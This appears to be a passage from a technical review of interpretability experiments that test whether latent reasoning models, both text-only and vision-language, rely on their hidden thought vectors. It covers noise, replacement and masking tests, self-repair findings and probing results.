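The experiments used different checkpoints, and Aswal and colleagues altered nearly all the thoughts, so this is only a possible account. But it shows that the two results are compatible, because random noise can erase a thought's content and still be unlikely to steer the model through that thought.

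### Does amplification show ordinary use?

Aswal and colleagues conclude that the ProsQA thoughts still have a graded influence and that the models do not strictly bypass them. The flip rates support the claim that the thoughts can influence the answer, but they do not establish whether the thoughts do so in an ordinary run.

Suppose the right name leads the wrong one by a score of

10 + 0.1t

where t is a number stored in a thought and normally lies between −1 and 1. The lead then varies between 9.9 and 10.1, and the model always gives the right name. If an experimenter pushed t below −100, the answer would flip. The influence of t is real, but it has never determined an answer.

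The ProsQA results look much like this. Deleting or doubling the sensitive part changed essentially no Coconut answers, and only scaling it by larger factors did. The search for sensitive directions also favours a positive result, since it picks the directions in which a small change affects the loss most, and almost any vector the model can attend to will have some direction like that.

A change of 9% in length is not extreme by itself, but it could still be extreme for that direction. If the sensitive part hardly varies from question to question, five times its usual value may be something the model never meets. Exchanging the sensitive part between two questions would test this, because each value would then be one that the model produces itself. If the answers followed the exchange, that would be good evidence of ordinary use. (The paper doesn't report this experiment.)

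The graded view does describe the arithmetic results better than a single label of "used" or "unused" would. Restoring the thoughts moved Llama CODI's output part of the way back, and so did restoring the question. Removing the thoughts cut its accuracy by about half.

Aswal and colleagues also looked for signs of influence in how thoughts change from step to step. On ProsQA, each of GPT-2 Coconut's thoughts was close to a copy of the one before, which would make sense if the model did little with them. But Llama Coconut's thoughts were nearly static on GSM8K as well, and removing them lowered accuracy by 21 points. Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that the link between geometry and influence did not carry over cleanly from GPT-2 to Llama. They also accept that their interventions may push models outside their normal range, and that finding an influential direction does not prove a mechanism.

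### Self-repair

A model may normally use its thoughts but still cope when they are damaged. Ordinary transformers can compensate for damage in a similar way. In the earlier example where GPT-2 small has to supply the name "Mary", a few attention heads copy the name to the output. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) disabled those heads and found that others, which had contributed little before, took over the copying.

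McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this more generally in *The Hydra Effect*. They disabled one attention layer and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might have taught it to cope with damage. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found compensation after disabling single heads in several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. One cause was the final normalisation, which scales up what remains if disabling a head shortens the residual stream.

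Because of self-repair, accuracy that survives noise is only weak evidence that a component was unused. In the GPT-2 example, the output hardly degrades, even though the heads were performing the task until the experimenter disabled them. A latent reasoning model might likewise take the 8 from its thought in every ordinary run and work it out from the question only when noise destroys the stored value. Aswal and colleagues give this as a reason not to treat surviving accuracy as proof of a shortcut.

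No cited paper has shown that noise in a latent thought triggers this kind of repair, and the accuracy drops in Llama CODI and mixed-stage Coconut show that models don't reliably compensate for damaged thoughts. A simpler possibility is that the model computes the 8 both ways in every run, so losing one copy makes no difference and no repair has to be triggered.

A proposed experiment could tell these apart by changing the numbers in the question, keeping the thoughts from the original question, and measuring how much the answer changes with and without noise in those thoughts. If the answer changes even when the thoughts are clean, the model was already using the direct route from the question. If it changes only when they are noisy, the model has switched to a backup route. The tracing results suggest that for ProsQA the direct route dominates in ordinary runs.

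### Unnecessary is still a finding

Someone who thinks the thoughts are redundant can reply that self-repair doesn't matter. A model that gets 99% of its answers right with ruined thoughts doesn't need their content to reach that accuracy, even if it uses the content when the thoughts are intact. Dilgren and Wiegreffe interpret their results this way. They accept that the models might perform some kind of search when they have all their thoughts, or while reading the question, but conclude that latent thoughts are not necessary for high accuracy on these benchmarks. They recommend checking that thoughts are necessary before studying how a model uses them.

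That reply is sound, and for some purposes the relevant question is whether the thoughts are necessary. A company that wants faster answers to questions like those in ProsQA can leave the thoughts out. Anyone who claims that Coconut is accurate because it uses the thoughts to search has to explain why it is just as accurate without them.

For monitoring, whether the thoughts affect the answer when they are present matters more than whether the model could answer without them. A model could reach a decision through its thoughts even if it could have reached it another way, and a monitor that ignored those thoughts would miss the cause of the decision.

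Replacing the thoughts with real ones from another question helps show whether a model uses its thoughts even when it doesn't need them. Real thoughts look normal, so they are less likely than noise to trigger a backup route. If accuracy holds up under noise but the answers change to match the replacement thoughts, the model uses its thoughts without needing them. If neither noise nor replacement changes the answers, a shortcut is the better explanation.

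## The same test in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. A vision encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, called visual tokens, which the language model takes as input along with the question. Several groups have added latent reasoning to these models, hoping hidden vectors can hold spatial detail that is hard to put into words.

As in Coconut, the model feeds its last hidden state back as the next input. The difference lies in the training. Each training question comes with an intermediate image, usually a close-up of the part of the picture that matters, and an extra loss pulls the fed-back vectors towards a representation of that image. These vectors are latent visual tokens. At test time the model has no intermediate image and must produce the tokens itself, often 6 to 12 of them:

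image → question → text → begin marker → latent visual tokens → end marker → text → answer

A vision-language model can bypass its latent tokens much more easily than a text-only model can, because the original picture stays in the sequence and every later position can attend to it. A model that ignores its thoughts on an arithmetic problem still has to work out the intermediate results somewhere else. But a close-up contains nothing that wasn't already in the picture, so a model that ignores the close-up only has to attend to the right region of the original.

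### Noise matched to real latent tokens

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, ran the noise test on Mirage, a model trained for spatial planning puzzles such as finding a route around obstacles. They matched the noise to the mean and standard deviation of real latent tokens to keep its size typical. The table gives accuracy in percent after each of Mirage's two training stages.

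| What the model received | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own latent tokens | 64.2 | 77.0 |
| One fixed vector in every position | 64.0 | 77.2 |
| Its own tokens plus noise | 64.0 | 76.7 |
| Noise alone | 64.5 | 76.2 |
| Values close to zero | 65.0 | 35.5 |

Replacing the tokens with noise is a stricter test than adding noise of the same size, and it lowered the score by at most 0.8 points. Near-zero values lowered the score by 41.5 points after stage 2, but the model had started repeating itself, so they probably damaged it in the way zeros damaged the chess model.

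The researchers also found that Mirage's latent tokens barely differ from one puzzle to the next, so how they matched the noise matters. Matching every coordinate separately would have made the "noise" a near copy of the real token. Their formula instead has a mean of zero and a single standard deviation, which suggests a random direction.

They tried only the fixed vector on Monet, a more general model. On VStar, a set of 191 questions about small details in cluttered scenes, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.3%, a difference of one correct answer. Scores on two other benchmarks fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points. They had also trained a model to describe intermediate images in words, and altering its descriptions cut its VStar accuracy from 85.9% to 22.5%. That comparison overstates the difference because the altered descriptions, unlike the fixed vector, supported a wrong answer.

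### Realistic tokens from the wrong image

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested four architectures that differ mainly in what the latent tokens learn to imitate:

- **LVR** uses the visual tokens of the relevant region, taken from the encoding of the whole picture.
- **LanteRn** encodes the close-up separately.
- **ILVR** produces several blocks of latent tokens and takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of itself.
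- **Monet** imitates the hidden states of a teacher model that can see the close-up.

The researchers replaced the latent tokens with Gaussian noise (σ = 1), with zeros, or with realistic tokens made from a region of an unrelated picture. They also skipped the tokens altogether. The wrong-image tokens resemble what the model met in training but contain nothing relevant to the question. These are some of the results, in percent:

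| Model and benchmark | Own tokens | Noise | Zeros | Skipped | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVR, VStar | 80 | 81 | 80 | 81 | 81 |
| LanteRn after reinforcement learning, VStar | 72 | 70 | 70 | 71 | 71 |
| Monet after reinforcement learning, VStar | 82 | 80 | 80 | 78 | 79 |
| ILVR, VStar | 63 | 60 | 65 | 46 | 61 |
| Monet before reinforcement learning, VisCoT | 76 | 71 | 41 | 78 | 75 |
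| Monet before reinforcement learning, GQA | 70.2 | 41.7 | 33.8 | 33.1 | 69.8 |

VisCoT comes from the main training data of three of the four models, and GQA asks multi-step questions about photographs.

In the last row, noise lowers Monet's accuracy by 28.5 points, but tokens from the wrong image lower it by only 0.4. Like RoT on arithmetic, this version of Monet apparently needs realistic latent tokens but hardly depends on what they contain. The other exceptions also depend on how the researchers remove or replace the tokens. On VStar, ILVR loses 17 points when they skip its tokens but no more than 3 under any replacement. On VisCoT, the early Monet loses 35 points when zeros replace its tokens but gains 2 with no tokens.

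Viveiros and colleagues therefore count a model as relying on its latent tokens only if it does better with them than under each of the four interventions, because if even one uninformative substitute preserves accuracy, the content was unnecessary. None of 18 combinations of model and benchmark met this standard at the 5% level. The standard favours finding a bypass, since the best of four noisy scores will tend to look good, and a test of 191 questions can't detect a small loss. VisCoT, with 3,000 questions, gives firmer evidence. On it, replacing ILVR's latent tokens with zeros lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and skipping them lowered it by 2.2, both too large to be chance, but using tokens from the wrong image raised it by 1.3.

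An experimenter also has to check that the model produces latent tokens. ILVR produced them on only 1.1% of GQA questions, so its unchanged accuracy of 83.9% across all five conditions doesn't show whether it relies on them.

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports results with zeros. On unmodified VStar questions, LVR stayed at 72% and a model called SkiLa at 73%, while Monet fell from 70% to 62%. On two other benchmarks, the losses ranged from 0.7 to 8 points, with samples of 100 to 150 questions.

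Monet's 8-point loss on VStar is larger than the 2 points that Viveiros and colleagues measured for the version trained with reinforcement learning. Scoring could account for some of the gap. Viveiros and colleagues noticed that this version sometimes stops before giving its final answer when its latent tokens are disturbed, so they added "Therefore, the final answer is" and let it finish. Counting unfinished outputs as wrong would make the measured drop larger.

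### Making the latent tokens necessary

Noise might have little effect on accuracy because the model ignores even good latent tokens, or because its own tokens are too poor to help. To distinguish these explanations, Viveiros and colleagues gave the models "oracle" tokens, computed from the true intermediate image. On VisCoT this raised accuracy by 0 to 4 points. LVR had the largest gain, from 73% to 77%, but it reached 78% with no latent tokens.

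They blame the training data. If a close-up adds no information to the picture, training does little to make the model use its latent tokens. To test this, they retrained LanteRn on pictures with the relevant region masked, but still computed the oracle tokens from the unmasked close-up. They trained comparison models with pause tokens in place of the latent ones.

| Tokens at test time | Ordinary pictures | Relevant region masked |
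|---|---|---|
| Oracle tokens | 79% | 75% |
| Wrong image | 78% | 61% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% |
| Separate model trained with pause tokens | 79% | 59% |

This is a valuable check on the noise test itself, because here the latent tokens contain information that the model can't get elsewhere. Noise lowered accuracy by 16 points, to exactly the level of a model that had never had access to the hidden region, so it seems to have removed the content and done no further harm. The result also strengthens the evidence that the model doesn't rely on its latent tokens for ordinary pictures, where accuracy held up under noise, since the same test can detect reliance in the same architecture.

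However, the oracle tokens came from outside the model, which could not have produced them from a masked picture. A second dataset, built from shapes like Tetris pieces, removes that limitation. Each problem shows one shape before and after a rotation, and the model must apply the same rotation to another shape and pick the result from four options. The intermediate image shows the rotated shape, which the model could in principle work out from the input.

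With oracle tokens, the retrained LanteRn got 86% right. Noise reduced this to 26%, about the level of guessing. With its own tokens, the model scored only 33%, about the same as a model trained with pause tokens (34%). Noise therefore lowers the model's score by 60 points when applied to the oracle tokens, but by only 7 when applied to its own. The second drop is small because the tokens the model generates carry little useful information, not because it ignores latent tokens. Its own tokens were nearly identical across problems, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

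### Hiding the picture from the answer

*Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) makes the latent tokens necessary without covering up any part of the picture. Its method, LIVR, appends 16 learned tokens to the prompt. These are ordinary inputs with trainable embeddings, not hidden states that the model feeds back. During the first stage of training, an attention mask prevents the question and the answer from attending to the picture, so all visual information has to pass through the latent tokens. The second stage removes the mask.

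The mask must also apply to the question tokens, because they could otherwise collect visual information and pass it on to the answer. When Li, Shang and colleagues masked only the answer during training, final accuracy at choosing the better bounding box for an object was 77.87%, compared with 83.61% for the full method.

They then tested the trained model on the same task with the picture visible or hidden, and with or without the latent tokens. A control model had the same extra tokens but was never trained with the mask.

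| Model | Picture | With latent tokens | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIVR | Visible | 83.61% | 76.23% |
| LIVR | Hidden | 70.49% | 43.44% |
| Control | Visible | 79.51% | 79.51% |
| Control | Hidden | 43.44% | Not reported |

By calculation, the scores all fit whole numbers of correct answers out of 122. With the picture hidden, the latent tokens account for 33 correct answers, far more than chance would produce. The task has two options, so 43.44% is within sampling error of the 50% expected from guessing. With the picture visible, removing the tokens reduces the number of correct answers by a net 9. This is weaker evidence because it is unknown how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

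Adding noise to the latent tokens while the picture stays visible tests whether the answer depends on them in an ordinary run. Hiding the picture tests whether the tokens can carry enough information to replace it. Two hypothetical cases show how the results could differ. If the tokens held a perfect copy of the relevant region, noise might have no effect because the model could still look at the picture, yet accuracy with the picture hidden would be high. If the tokens only indicated where to look, noise would lower accuracy, but the tokens would be useless with the picture hidden. LIVR's tokens can clearly carry visual content, and the 7-point drop is the relevant figure for how much the model relies on that content when it can see the picture.

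The control might have failed under the mask even if its latent tokens held useful visual information, because it had never had to answer without seeing the picture. Its score is therefore weaker evidence than it appears for Li, Shang and colleagues' conclusion that the tokens contain no such information.

*Beyond Visual Memory* removed access to the picture in another way, by blanking it and inserting latent tokens that the same model had produced when the picture was visible. One model's accuracy was 84.5% with the picture, 22.8% without it and 27.6% with the inserted tokens. The sample was small, but the result agrees with a test of Monet by Li, Chen and colleagues. Given only its latent tokens and 30 new questions about the same regions, Monet did worse than models that guessed from the question text. In both cases, training had supervised the tokens with visual targets but left the picture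 visible. LIVR used no visual targets, which suggests that blocking direct access to the picture matters more than specifying what the tokens should represent.

### Markers and written text

A model can also rely on the markers around its latent tokens instead of the tokens' contents. *Beyond Visual Memory* tested the tokens and their two markers separately in six versions of three models. Replacing the tokens' contents with zeros, random vectors or fixed vectors changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points. Zeroing the markers instead lowered accuracy by 58.5 and 65.1 points in two of the versions, and on VStar these models kept starting new latent blocks without ever finishing. The markers had come to control when the models entered and left latent reasoning. Noise that also reached the markers could therefore cause a large drop in accuracy unrelated to visual content.

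Information can also reach the answer through text, because these models usually write some reasoning around their latent tokens. *Mental Imagery That Matters* (2026) measured how different edits changed the log-probability of a model's own answer. In four models, removing, replacing or reordering the latent tokens had little effect, while the same edits to the written reasoning typically lowered the log-probability more.

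The experiment kept the rest of the recorded reasoning fixed, so it would miss any effect the latent tokens had by changing the text the model wrote after them, such as "the sign is red".

### Does decodability predict sensitivity?

*Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) compares probing with corruption in five variants of LVR, all trained from the same 3-billion-parameter model. For each variant, Zhang, Fang and Liang trained one probe to predict the answer letter from the latent token that the model feeds back and another to predict it from the state that produces the answer. The difference between the two probes' accuracies, called the decodability gap, ranged from 14.1 to 36.6 points.

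They then corrupted the latent tokens on VStar. Even the largest noise, σ = 1, was only about as large as the tokens' normal variation, so replacing the tokens with zeros or with tokens from other questions was a stricter test. The table shows how accuracy changed across the five variants and how those changes correlated with the gap. The paper reports the correlations for σ = 0.1 and for zeros, and the other three are calculated from its accuracy figures.

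| Corruption | Change in accuracy, points | Correlation with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | −1.6 to +2.6 | −0.93 |
| Noise, σ = 0.3 | −1.0 to +4.2 | −0.33 |
| Noise, σ = 1 | −2.1 to +3.1 | −0.49 |
| Zeros | −2.6 to +2.1 | −0.77 |
| Another question's tokens | −0.5 to +2.6 | −0.22 |

A negative correlation means that variants with a larger gap tended to lose more accuracy, or gain less. Zhang, Fang and Liang conclude that the gap predicts how much a variant relies on its latent tokens, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation is strongest for noise too weak to remove much content and shrinks as the noise gets stronger, whereas reliance on content should produce the opposite pattern. The largest change, 4.2 points, amounts to 8 of 191 questions. Two of the five variants had both the smallest gaps and much lower accuracy than the rest (57%, compared with about 70%), so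 the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between weak and strong models.

The probe on the latent token itself scored between 32.5% and 41.9%, while always answering A would have scored 37%. Its accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of the weakest noise (−0.02). Neither decoding these tokens nor corrupting them revealed much of the answer, yet the variants differed by up to 14.6 points on VStar. Zhang, Fang and Liang suggest that the loss on the latent tokens changed the model through its shared weights, much as staged training seems to have improved Coconut on ProsQA.
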